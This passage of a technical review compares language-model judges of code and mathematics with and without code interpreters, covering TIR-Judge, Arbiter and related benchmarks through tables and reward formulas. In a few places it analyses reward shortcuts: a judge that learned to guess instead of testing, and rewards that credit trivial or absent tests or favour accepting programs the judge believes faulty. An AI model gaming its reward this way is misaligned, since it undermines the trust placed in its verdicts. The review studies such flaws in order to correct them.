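| Simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% | 71% |
| ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% | 38% |

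The two scores with tools are almost the same because the same procedure produced nearly all the verdicts. As on the factual texts, changing the prompt alone made a large difference: switching from the simple prompt to ArenaHard corrected 51% of the errors. The tools still scored 4.6 points higher than ArenaHard, with an interval of about ±3.7 if the scores are treated as independent. This is fairly good evidence that the procedure helps on ordinary mathematical mistakes. However, the judges with tools also used more computation and ran only once, while the reading-only scores are averages of five runs.

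RewardMATH is a fairer test of tools than the 116 grade-school problems because its pairs weren't selected based on GPT-4o's failures. A section below covers later experiments on mathematics, which also use solvers and proof checkers.

### Losses on easy programs

HumanEval contains short programming exercises, and the version used here covers several programming languages. GPT-4-class judges already chose the correct program more than 97% of the time just by reading the code. Adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points, which would take a judge that starts at 97% from three errors in 100 to 12.

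Findeis and colleagues suspect that the execution procedure adds noise. One possible source is that OpenAI's interpreter runs Python, so a judge testing a program in another language may have to translate it or fall back on reading it. More generally, when a judge that only reads the code is right 97% of the time, a tool has to be wrong less than 3% of the time on the items where it changes the verdict, or it should change the verdict only when there is strong evidence. The procedure has no such safeguard, since step 1 only checks whether running code might help.

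Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 failures by hand, but all came from the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, so they don't explain the results on code. Nearly half of the items in those parts concern safety, where the judge should often prefer an answer that refuses a dangerous request. In nine of the 30 cases the system used an unsuitable tool, for example by checking the facts in an answer that should have been a refusal. In 18 cases the judge was wrong both with and without tools. Six cases fall in both groups, so the two explanations cover 21 of the 30. No equivalent review exists for the contest programs or mathematics problems, where it would be more useful to know whether the judge wrote a bad test, misread the output or ignored it.

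### The same tools without the procedure

Another experiment by Findeis and colleagues separates the effect of having tools from the effect of the procedure for using them. They gave GPT-4o the code interpreter and web search through OpenAI's standard interface, kept the simple or ArenaHard prompt, and let the model decide when to use the tools. They tested this setup on the contest programs, the grade-school problems, the long factual texts, and the chat and safety items.

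Accuracy did not improve noticeably on any of the four, and in some cases it fell. When GPT-4o had tools and was given the ArenaHard prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the verdict could not be counted. This happened most on the factual texts and the chat and safety items.

The model and its tools were roughly the same as in the procedure that scored 72% on contest programs, but that procedure made GPT-4o test each program separately, told it to think of unit tests, and gave it the results in a fixed form. This comparison has a weakness too, because the procedure also uses more computation. But it rules out the simplest explanation of the APPS result, that being able to run code is enough to make a model a better judge of code.

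GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o came out before 2025, so the sizes of these effects are mainly of historical interest. Xu and colleagues tested tool use without additional training on newer models and a wider range of tasks.

### Untrained tool use in newer models

Xu and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the commercial model Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each model judged the same pairs with and without a Python interpreter. The pairs came from CodeJudgeBench and from Frick and colleagues' PPE Correctness, which includes short Python exercises (MBPP-Plus), competition mathematics (MATH) and IFEval. They also reported separate scores for the code and mathematics parts of two general benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, first without and then with the interpreter.

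| Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: CodeJudgeBench | 34.5 → 29.2 | 60.8 → 54.9 | 66.5 → 66.3 |
| Code: MBPP-Plus | 59.7 → 58.9 | 57.8 → 54.3 | 86.5 → 85.2 |
| Code: RM-Bench | 67.3 → 63.2 | 61.6 → 60.8 | 80.0 → 69.5 |
| Code: JudgeBench | 70.7 → 58.5 | 66.3 → 61.0 | 88.1 → 88.1 |
| Mathematics: MATH | 83.1 → 83.3 | 80.2 → 85.2 | 85.5 → 87.5 |
| Mathematics: RM-Bench | 81.7 → 83.2 | 82.9 → 82.4 | 75.6 → 76.0 |
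| Mathematics: JudgeBench | 69.1 → 72.7 | 75.0 → 78.2 | 85.7 → 89.3 |
| Instructions: IFEval | 60.7 → 62.3 | 58.4 → 60.8 | 75.0 → 84.0 |

Giving judges a code interpreter lowered their accuracy on code in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On mathematics, accuracy rose in eight of nine comparisons. Some of the changes are too small to be meaningful on their own, but the direction is consistent. With the interpreter, Qwen3-8B made 25% fewer errors on MATH and 15% more on CodeJudgeBench.

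The 5.9-point fall on CodeJudgeBench is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval around the difference is about ±1.9 points with all 5,352 pairs and ±3.0 with only the 2,103 code-generation pairs. Several pairs can share a problem, so the true interval is somewhat wider. Gemini-2.5-Flash's fall of 0.2 points is effectively no change.

Xu and colleagues scored each pair in a single random order. They later reversed the order of each pair and retested the Qwen3 models with the interpreter. Qwen3-8B scored 55.0% on CodeJudgeBench, almost the same as before. Its score on MATH fell from 85.2% to 83.3%, so part of the five-point gain there may depend on the order. They did not report reversed-order scores for the models without the interpreter.

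A likely reason for the contrast is that a judge can calculate the answer to many mathematics problems with a short program and compare it with the two answers it was given, whereas to judge two programs it has to find an input on which they behave differently and know which output is right. Testing an easy input that both programs pass may only make the judge more confident in the wrong one.

The size of the loss differed between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost almost nothing on CodeJudgeBench and gained nine points on IFEval, compared with 2.4 for Qwen3-8B, but it lost 10.5 points on RM-Bench's code pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute declines of this kind to a limit on tool calls, since Gemini sometimes kept calling the interpreter and never reached a verdict. These runs rightly count as failures, but they are little evidence of how well the model interprets test results.

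### Larger losses when scoring one program at a time

Most of the losses on code were larger with pointwise judging, in which the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. A tie earned half credit, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 50%.

| Pairs, scored pointwise | Qwen3-8B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| CodeJudgeBench | 54.9 → 45.9 | 53.3 → 47.9 |
| MBPP-Plus | 58.9 → 56.0 | 63.0 → 58.7 |
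| MATH | 64.2 → 72.4 | 79.5 → 86.0 |
| IFEval | 57.4 → 34.0 | 63.9 → 73.5 |

On CodeJudgeBench, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 9.0 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's by 5.4, leaving both below the 50% expected from guessing. The mathematics scores rose more than they did in the pairwise format, although Qwen3-8B started from a much lower score.

Qwen3-8B's 34.0% on IFEval is hard to explain by poor judgment alone, because a judge that guesses should score near 50%. Qwen3-4B's scores on CodeJudgeBench, 16.6% without the interpreter and 18.0% with it, are even harder to explain this way. Many of its replies probably contained no usable score, for instance because they reached the length limit, and so counted as wrong. Its pairwise score of 34.5% suggests the same problem. This model's later gains on CodeJudgeBench may therefore come partly from learning to finish its answers.

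### Whether failed code explains the losses

The simplest explanation for the losses is that the models wrote code that didn't run. Xu and colleagues report how often this happened for the judges based on Qwen3-8B. "Zero" and "Distill" are two trained versions.

| Type of failure | Untrained tool use | Trained, Distill | Trained, Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 4.95% | 3.65% | 1.20% |
| Runtime error | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
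| Format error | 0.97% | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Syntax and format errors together affected 5.9% of cases under untrained tool use, too few to explain the pointwise loss of 9.0 points. They could explain the whole pairwise loss on CodeJudgeBench, which was also 5.9 points, only if every error turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. That is an extreme assumption, because Qwen3-8B without tools was already wrong on 39% of the pairs, and an error on one of those would not lower accuracy. If the errors fell evenly across the pairs and always led to a wrong verdict, accuracy would fall by 3.6 points. If the judge instead guessed after each error, it would fall by 0.6 points.

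The two trained judges provide stronger evidence against this explanation, because their results suggest that syntax errors and accuracy are only loosely related. The Distill version made syntax errors in 3.65% of cases, not much less than the untrained model, yet it scored 70.0% on CodeJudgeBench, compared with 54.9% for the untrained model with the same interpreter. The Zero version made a third as many syntax errors as Distill but scored slightly lower, at 69.3%.

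These error rates may not describe CodeJudgeBench itself, because the paper doesn't break them down by benchmark. The row of zeros for runtime errors is also suspicious. Xu and colleagues mention elsewhere that their trained judge sometimes refers to undefined variables, which normally causes a runtime error in Python. Faulty contest programs should also crash occasionally. Some failures must have gone uncounted or been caught by the judge's own code.

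Much of the loss therefore probably comes from code that runs but doesn't answer the question. In one example, a judge that had already been trained was checking an answer to an instruction that asked for a numbered list with each item beginning with a capital letter. The judge wrote a search pattern that required the capital letter directly after the number, but the answer had asterisks there to make the text bold. The code ran without an error but found none of the seven list items, and the judge gave the answer the lowest possible score. Xu and colleagues note that counting the items by reading would have been simpler and more reliable.

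The prompts may also have contributed to the loss on code. Under the prompts printed in the paper, a model judging without tools has to reason in writing before its verdict, while a model with tools may use Python and doesn't have to write out its reasoning. If Xu and colleagues used these prompts for the untrained models, some of the loss could come from less careful reading. Keeping the prompts otherwise identical would have avoided this.

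### How Xu and colleagues trained a judge to use the interpreter

Xu and colleagues trained their judges, called TIR-Judge (short for tool-integrated reasoning), with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Of the 26,361 judgments in the training set, about a quarter concerned code and 30% mathematics. The rest covered general reasoning, instruction following, helpfulness and safety.

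An attempt earns the reward

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × T)

R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the attempt also meets the tool and format conditions and 0 otherwise. The reward can therefore be 0, 0.1 or 1. The tool condition requires all the code to run without errors and the judge to call the interpreter at most three times. The format condition requires the verdict and the code to appear in the prescribed form. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, it also requires the judge to run no code, which discourages the judge from calling the interpreter when there is nothing to calculate.

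The training method compares eight attempts at the same item. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct and meet all the conditions, two are correct but contain broken code, and four are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. The advantages are about +1.7 for the first two attempts, −0.4 for the correct attempts with broken code and −0.7 for the wrong ones. Training therefore discourages correct verdicts with broken code, as long as the model sometimes reaches a correct verdict without broken code. If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, the method discards the item.

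Xu and colleagues also exclude the interpreter's output from the text that the model learns to produce. Otherwise the model could learn to write plausible output itself instead of learning what code to run.

The reward checks whether the code ran but not whether it tested anything relevant. A judge that runs a trivial test, then picks the right program by reading, earns the full reward. A judge that runs nothing apparently earns it too, since it has no broken code and makes no excess calls. The reward therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut in one of Deng and colleagues' training runs, where the judge almost stopped using its interpreter. Their main method, covered in the next section, instead rewards confirmed counterexamples.

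The two versions of TIR-Judge start training differently. For Distill, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote about 10,000 judgments using code, all with correct verdicts, and the smaller model learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained Zero without a teacher model. They first used reinforcement learning, then collected its successful judgments and retrained the original model on them before another round of reinforcement learning. When several judgments on an item succeeded, they kept the one with the fewest tool calls or the shortest text. Training the 8-billion-parameter model cost about $690 for Zero and $340 for Distill.

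### What training added

The trained judges were more accurate than the same model without tools on both code and mathematics. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent and includes two versions of RRM, a judge trained to reason in text only.

| Judge | CodeJudgeBench | MBPP-Plus | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reading only | 60.8 | 57.8 | 80.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained tool use | 54.9 | 54.3 | 85.2 | 60.8 |
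| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 70.0 | 63.2 | 90.4 | 85.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 69.3 | 68.8 | 94.0 | 80.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | 70.8 | 67.3 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| RRM-7B, text only | 63.4 | 61.2 | 88.0 | 53.6 |
| RRM-32B, text only | 76.3 | 72.8 | 94.3 | 60.2 |

TIR-Judge-Zero 8B made 22% fewer errors than Qwen3-8B without tools on CodeJudgeBench, and 70% fewer on MATH. The gains on code were smaller in the pointwise format, where the judge rates each answer separately. In that format, the four trained judges scored between 59.9% and 61.9% on CodeJudgeBench, compared with 54.9% for Qwen3-8B without tools.

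These comparisons combine the effect of running code with the effect of training on 26,361 judgments, which might also have improved a judge that only reads. Xu and colleagues addressed this for the first round of reinforcement learning by training a control judge without code execution. The judge with execution was more accurate on all the reasoning and instruction-following sets they compared, including MBPP-Plus and MATH, but the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety.

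This control is the best evidence in either study that running code improves accuracy beyond the effect of extra training, but it is incomplete. Xu and colleagues show the results only in a chart without printed values. They also left out CodeJudgeBench, so the control doesn't show how many of the 8.5 points gained there came from the interpreter. The only programs in the control come from MBPP-Plus, a set of short exercises.

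RRM-32B, a text-only judge, scored 76.3% on CodeJudgeBench, against 70.8% for the best version of TIR-Judge, and the two were about equal on MATH. But RRM-32B has at least four times as many parameters and was trained on about 16 times as much data, so its higher score doesn't show that reading code works better than running it. At a more similar size, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B beat RRM-7B by 5.9 points on CodeJudgeBench, though these two also differ in base model and training.

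Longer reasoning by the base model might also have produced much of the gain on code, because Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the model averaged 65.6% in Jiang and colleagues' tests, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because of different prompts and the averaging over both answer orders. The missing experiment would compare Qwen3-8B with and without the interpreter, keeping reasoning on and the token budget the same.

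The interpreter helps most when it is obvious what code to run, as on IFEval. Every trained judge with the interpreter scored above 80% there, while neither RRM judge scored much above 60%, even at 32 billion parameters. Counting words and letters is difficult for a language model but easy in Python, and the instruction usually specifies the correct check.

### Choosing among several candidate programs

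Xu and colleagues also used TIR-Judge for best-of-n selection. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 programming tasks that use many kinds of library functions, the judges chose among existing programs from three models. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

| Way of choosing a program | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One program per task, no selection | 32.3% |
| Majority vote | 35.8% |
| RRM-7B, pairwise | 38.9% |
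| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, pairwise | 42.8% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B, pointwise | 43.0% |

TIR-Judge scores about four points higher than RRM-7B. The pointwise judge did as well as the pairwise one, even though pointwise scores were much lower on CodeJudgeBench. In selection, a judge doesn't have to rank every pair correctly as long as it ranks a working program first.

The gains on competition mathematics look larger, but the two contests used, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. On AIME 2025, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 4 problems when a majority vote selected its answers, 11 when RRM-7B did and 14 when TIR-Judge-Zero 8B did. For a stronger generator that already solved 24 with a majority vote, selection by TIR-Judge-Zero 8B made no difference. Neither experiment includes the same model using tools without being trained to, or the control trained without code execution, so they show that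 TIR-Judge is a useful selector but not how much of its advantage comes from running code.

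## How much does running code help on the hardest competition programs?

A code interpreter helped existing models much less on the hardest contest programs than on easier ones. In the harder part of USACO-Judge, the benchmark built by Deng and colleagues, it raised one open model's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and another's by 8.9. Training the first model to use the interpreter added another 19 points. GPT-5.5, a commercial model that ran no code, was still more accurate than any of these models.

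### What the judge has to submit

Each judge gets a problem statement and one program, but not the official tests or a reference solution. A judge with tools can run Python code and shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can compile and test the program. It then submits a verdict, a short diagnosis of the fault and a Python generator that prints one input meant to break the program. It leaves the generator empty if it accepts the program or judges that it doesn't compile. The reading-only judges get almost the same prompt but submit no diagnosis.

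A rejection also includes a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit. Deng and colleagues score only whether the judge accepts or rejects a program, because an official contest system reports the first test that fails and the program may have several faults.

Five language models and five human competitive programmers wrote the 900 programs. The easy part has 270 programs for problems from the two lower divisions of the contest, and the hard part has 630 for problems from the upper divisions and the US Open. Each part has two faulty programs for every accepted one. In the hard part, Deng and colleagues spread the faulty programs evenly over five score bands, so a fifth of them earned 80 to 99 of the 100 points. These programs pass most official tests, and a judge is unlikely to find their faults by running the examples in the problem statement.

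### The same models with and without tools

Deng and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion), with and without running code. Arbiter is the Qwen model after training. The table shows verdict accuracy and the share of the reading-only model's errors that each version corrected.

| Judge | Easy programs | Errors recovered | Hard programs | Errors recovered |
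|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reading only | 66.42% | – | 64.55% | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, untrained tool use | 85.56% | 57% | 65.34% | 2% |
| Arbiter | 94.20% | 83% | 84.50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading only | 74.94% | – | 68.68% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, untrained tool use | 96.30% | 85% | 77.62% | 29% |

With or without tools, Qwen's accuracy on hard programs was below the 66.7% that a judge would get by rejecting them all. DeepSeek's gain of 8.9 points is probably real, since its 95% interval is about ±5 points. That interval treats the scores and the programs as independent, although each problem has 30 programs.

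Each comparison used the same model and programs, but not the same amount of computation. On hard programs, Qwen wrote more than six times as many tokens with tools as without, and DeepSeek wrote about twice as many (46,300 compared with 22,000). Some of DeepSeek's gain might therefore have come from longer reasoning.

Qwen's accuracy on hard programs stays flat because two large changes almost cancel out. The next table shows correct and faulty programs separately. The figures for faulty programs are estimates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Where the two columns for faulty programs add up to less than 100%, the judge gave no usable verdict on the rest.

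| Judge on hard programs | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reading only | 25% | 13% | 85% | 55% |
| Qwen, untrained tool use | 61% | 21% | 67% | 64% |
| Arbiter | 67% | 7% | 93% | 80% |
| DeepSeek, reading only | 51% | 22% | 78% | 64% |
| DeepSeek, untrained tool use | 86% | 25% | 73% | 80% |

Without tools, Qwen rejected most programs, whether or not they were correct. With tools, it accepted far more of the correct programs and somewhat more of the faulty ones. Faulty programs outnumber correct ones two to one, so the losses on them counted more in plain accuracy. Tools raised Qwen's balanced accuracy by about 10 points and DeepSeek's by about 16.

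Qwen with tools also gave no usable verdict on about 12% of the faulty hard programs. It most likely ran out of time or tokens, and Deng and colleagues apparently counted these runs as errors. If they had counted every unfinished run as a rejection, Qwen's accuracy would have been about 73% instead of 65%. A developer could get much of that gain by adding this rule, without improving the model's judgment.

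### Fewer rejections but more counterexamples

On UOJ-Bench, the same tools made both models look worse at recognizing faulty programs. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese programming site where users can attack each other's accepted programs by submitting inputs meant to make them fail. The site checks that the input is legal, then runs both the target program and a reference solution on it. If the target fails, the site adds the input to its tests.

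The easy set has 479 programs that fail the site's standard tests, and the hard set has the 1,046 mentioned earlier, which pass them. Every program in both sets is faulty, so verdict accuracy here is the share of programs the judge rejects.

| Judge | Easy: rejected | Easy: broken by a counterexample | Hard: rejected | Hard: broken by a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reading only | 86.85% | 16.70% | 87.57% | 10.85% |
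| Qwen, untrained tool use | 71.82% | 41.34% | 67.43% | 31.47% |
| Arbiter | 87.61% | 61.48% | 83.40% | 50.66% |
| DeepSeek, reading only | 73.49% | 33.49% | 73.10% | 22.03% |
| DeepSeek, untrained tool use | 65.55% | 56.37% | 63.19% | 49.35% |

With tools, Qwen rejected a smaller share of the hard programs, down 20 percentage points, but found working counterexamples for almost three times as many. The share of its rejections that came with a working counterexample rose from about one in eight to almost half.

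One explanation is that Qwen rejects programs indiscriminately when it can only read them, but with tools accepts those it has tried and failed to break. Without tools, Qwen rejected most of the correct programs in USACO-Judge, which supports the first part of this explanation. The evidence for the second part is weaker. With tools, Qwen's rejection rate for faulty programs among the hard USACO-Judge problems fell by about 17 points, but only about eight of those points came from accepting more of them. The rest came from runs without a usable verdict. DeepSeek's rejection rate fell less, and since it nearly always finished, most of that fall came from accepting more faulty programs.

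The explanation is still an inference for UOJ-Bench. The benchmark has no correct programs, so it can't be used to measure how often judges wrongly reject them, and the published figures don't separate acceptances from unfinished runs.

### Wrong answers and slow programs

Tools helped mainly by improving the choice of input. Without tools, about 95% of the inputs that Qwen's generators printed for hard USACO-Judge programs were legal, but only 28% of those legal inputs broke the program. That share was 73% when Qwen had tools and 87% for Arbiter.

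However, untrained tool use exposed only one kind of fault more often. The published shares of each failure type imply the following for the faulty hard programs:

| Judge | Broken by a wrong answer | Broken by exceeding the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reading only | about 14% | about 6% |
| Qwen, untrained tool use | about 40% | at most 6% |
| Arbiter | about 52% | about 24% |

Comparing a program with a simple solution on small random inputs finds wrong answers, but a slow program may exceed its time limit only on an input near the maximum size. When Qwen had tools, 93% of the legal inputs it wrote for hard programs were smaller than one kilobyte. Arbiter learned to write large inputs as well as small ones.

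Arbiter's attack on the program with the 40-billion-step loop shows how reading code and running it can work together. Arbiter first compared the program with a simple solution on 2,000 random cases and found no difference. It then found from the source code that the loop's running time grows with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. It put all 200,000 cows in one group and ran the program, which timed out. More random testing would probably not have produced such an input.

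### Running code compared with trying more often

Because tool use takes more computation, a fair comparison gives the reading-only judge several attempts. Deng and colleagues sampled each version of Qwen up to eight times and counted a success if any attempt broke the program. One Arbiter run did better than eight reading-only attempts on every set. On hard USACO-Judge programs, eight attempts would take about 87,000 tokens, while one Arbiter run took 46,900 on average. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain Arbiter's advantage in finding counterexamples. For untrained tool use, Deng and colleagues chart the results of repeated attempts but don't print the values.

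Xu, Zhou and colleagues found no clear benefit from a narrower kind of execution feedback. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B ten attempts to break each program, either independently or in one continuing session. In the session, the model received an error log if its generator failed or its input was illegal, and the program's output if the attempt didn't break the program. The model broke about the same share of programs either way.

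This comparison is fairer than most because it equalizes the number of attempts. But after a failed attack, the feedback showed only that the program had printed the right output for that input. The model could not run its own experiments, such as comparing the program with a simple solution on thousands of inputs. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues asked the model to repair programs instead, similar feedback helped considerably, probably because a failed test shows what still has to change.

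A model can break many more programs with repeated attempts, even without feedback. Gemini-3-pro-preview, the strongest model that Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested, broke 44% of the hard programs in one attempt. On a sample of 100, it broke 93 with up to 100 attempts at each. The programs that survived typically failed only on very specific inputs or used random choices that made them hard to attack.

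Those 93 successes don't amount to 93% accuracy as a judge, because checking each attempt means running both the program and a reference solution, which a developer judging a new program usually doesn't have. If the program were correct, all 100 attempts would fail, and that still wouldn't prove it correct. Such searches can find unknown faults, though. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of 5,060 programs that had full marks on the site, although Xu, Zhou and colleagues had favoured problems with many successful past attacks.

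In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed components of an attacking system one at a time. The system attacked programs that passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official one. One component runs the target program on small trial inputs and uses Python to check, for example, whether a number will overflow. Others write the attack and revise it if it fails.

With GPT-5-mini, the full system broke 51.4% of the programs. It broke 49.9% without the component that runs trials and 46.6% without revision. The 1.5-point drop without trial runs understates the value of execution, because the rest of the system still got feedback from failed attacks. Switching off extended reasoning in another model, DeepSeek V3.2, cut its success rate from 64.8% to 23.8%, so a judge that can run code still depends heavily on reasoning to decide what to try.

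### Rewarding confirmed counterexamples

Arbiter learned through reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs, 85% of them faulty. As described earlier, a reward based only on the verdict led the model to guess. The share of runs without any tool call rose from 45% to above 70%. Deng and colleagues therefore made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on a working counterexample:

| Step, when the program is faulty | Reward |
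|---|---|
| The judge rejects the program | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The judge names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The judge receives the full reward of 1 for accepting a correct program. It receives a bonus of 0.10 for breaking a program that passed the official tests, which gives it a reason to look for faults that those tests miss. It receives nothing if its run exceeds the token budget. The diagnosis adds no reward, but the judge loses 0.05 if the diagnosis is too long.

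Under the new reward, a judge that rejected everything without supplying inputs would earn only about 0.04 per training program. But this reward has its own bias, toward accepting programs, because no input can prove that a program is correct. Suppose the judge has failed to find an input that breaks the program and estimates a 30% chance that the program is correct. Accepting earns 0.30 on average, while rejecting with a legal input that doesn't make the program fail earns at most 0.20, so the judge earns more by accepting a program that is probably faulty by its own estimate.

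Arbiter nevertheless rarely accepted faulty programs. On the hard part of USACO-Judge, training raised the share of faulty programs rejected from about 67% with untrained tool use to 93%, but it raised the share of correct programs accepted only from 61% to 67%. More than two-fifths of the improvement on faulty programs came from finishing runs that previously gave no verdict, and the rest came from fewer false acceptances.

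Finishing on time was also a problem during training. In one training run, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 steps, and the share of attempts that Deng and colleagues had to abort rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. They then penalized successful attempts that were much longer than others on the same program. When they applied this penalty continuously, counterexample success eventually fell from 62.3% to 59.1%, so they applied it only for certain periods.

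Deng and colleagues did not report a judge trained with the same reward but without tools. The difference between reading-only Qwen and Arbiter therefore combines the effects of execution and training. TIR-Judge, the trained judge in the previous section, had such a control, but the only programs it judged were short exercises.

### What human auditors found in the diagnoses

Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses, all about programs by GPT-OSS-120B. They judged 332 correct, 65 incorrect and three too vague to be useful. Of the correct diagnoses, 169 concerned accepted programs and 163 identified a real fault. In 134 of those 163, Arbiter pointed to the code responsible, and in 88 it also described the behaviour needed to fix it.

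The 65 incorrect diagnoses fall into four groups:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed a fault in a program with full marks, without a working counterexample | 37 |
| Discussed the behaviour of a program that doesn't compile | 21 |
| Named the wrong type of failure | 4 |
| Accepted a faulty program | 3 |

Arbiter compiled the program in several of the published examples and could have avoided the 21 errors in the second group by doing the same, so giving a judge a tool doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it for even the simplest check.

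The audit also suggests that false rejection is more common than the paper reports elsewhere. Arbiter wrongly rejected 37 (18%) of the 206 audited programs that had full marks and survived attack. Deng and colleagues report elsewhere that it rejected only 2.8% of the accepted programs by the same model. The audit has a different mix of problems because they sampled 100 diagnoses from each of the four contest divisions, but this may not explain such a large gap.

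A working counterexample is a good sign that the diagnosis is also right. Among programs that compile and for which Arbiter reported a counterexample, the input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others. For the other 28.4% of correct diagnoses, Arbiter identified the fault but failed to write an input that triggers it.

The diagnosis helped models repair programs more than the counterexample did. Deng and colleagues gave two models Arbiter's verdict along with either its diagnosis or the code of its input generator. The diagnosis led to higher scores in 10 of 12 comparisons, probably because the models could read the generator's code but couldn't run it, so they had to work out themselves why the input caused a failure.

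### Comparing programs without knowing the right output

Finding a counterexample is easier when there are two programs to compare, because the judge can look for an input on which their outputs differ without knowing which output is right. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to search for a legal input of this kind.

In one example, the task is to remove pairs of neighbouring numbers from a list until no pairs remain, maximizing the sum of the differences within the pairs. Two programs passed the benchmark's tests, but on the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96], one returned 159 and the other 167. The program that returned 167 was wrong because it paired numbers that were never neighbours.

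To choose among many candidates, Ma and colleagues let them vote. Let o_(i,j) be the output of candidate i on input j. The number of candidates that agree with it, including itself, is

v_(i,j) = number of candidates k with o_(k,j) = o_(i,j)

A candidate gets one point for each input on which its output is the most common, and the candidate with the most points is selected. If 40 of 64 candidates return 159 for an input and 24 return 167, each of the 40 gets a point. The method needs no reference solution, but it picks a wrong program if most candidates make the same mistake.

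During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of 1 for a legal input that separates two programs, 0 for a legal input that doesn't, and −1 for an illegal or missing input. The table shows the share of problems solved when each method chose from 64 programs written by Qwen3-235B. Both voting methods used 512 inputs per problem.

| Way of choosing | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
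|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75.4% | 74.7% | 37.1% | 23.6% | 39.7% |
| Reading-only reward model | 73.6% | 74.9% | 34.9% | 22.0% | 34.4% |
| Voting on random inputs | 82.2% | 78.9% | 44.2% | 29.7% | 45.4% |
| Voting on inputs found by the trained judge | 84.1% | 82.9% | 48.6% | 31.2% | 50.9% |

Random inputs alone produced between half and four-fifths of the total gain, and the trained search added the rest. The reward model did no better than random choice on most benchmarks, but it is a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well a strong judge could do by only reading the code. Both voting methods used the same number of inputs, but the trained judge needed a search of several turns for each input.

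Untrained tool use was again much less effective. When Ma and colleagues had untrained models use the search with 64 inputs, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 78.8% on LiveCodeBench and 43.3% on OJBench, and a 235-billion-parameter model reached 79.5% and 43.2%. Voting on 512 random inputs gave about the same results. The trained judge, also with 30 billion parameters, reached 82.4% and 47.3% with 64 inputs.

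Ma and colleagues also report that their method gains most on hard problems. On OJBench, it raised the share solved from 92.1% with random choice to 99.9% for easy problems, and from 9.9% to 44.0% for hard ones. The gain is larger on hard problems because there was more room for improvement. The method removed 99% of the errors on easy problems and 38% on hard ones, so its effectiveness still fell with difficulty, as it did on USACO-Judge. These figures probably leave out problems that no candidate solved, because no weighted average of them gives both overall scores, 48.6% for the method and 37.1% for random choice.

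Deng and colleagues used Arbiter for the same kind of selection, on new programs written by the two Qwen models that Ma and colleagues used. "Perfect choice" means picking a correct program whenever the pool contains one.

| 64 programs from | Benchmark | Random choice | Ma and colleagues | Arbiter, one run per program | Arbiter, eight runs | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 73.7% | 82.6% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
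| Qwen3-30B | OJBench | 28.9% | 34.9% | 43.6% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | OJBench | 37.1% | 48.6% | 53.3% | 56.1% | 62.1% |

Running Arbiter once on each program achieved 65% to 82% of the improvement that always picking the best program would bring, and running it eight times achieved 76% to 92%. Repeated runs help because even rare false acceptances add up in a large pool. Arbiter accepted 88.8% of the correct programs written by Qwen3-30B and 3.6% of the faulty ones. If only two of 64 programs were correct, one run on each would accept, on average, about two correct programs and about two faulty ones. More runs can tell them apart if Arbiter doesn't repeat the same mistakes.

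Arbiter's advantage over Ma and colleagues' method comes partly from factors other than better judging. Arbiter started from a newer model, the two methods used different amounts of computation, and the pools differed, as an earlier section discussed. Neither paper tried a strong reading-only judge on these pools.

### Strong models that only read

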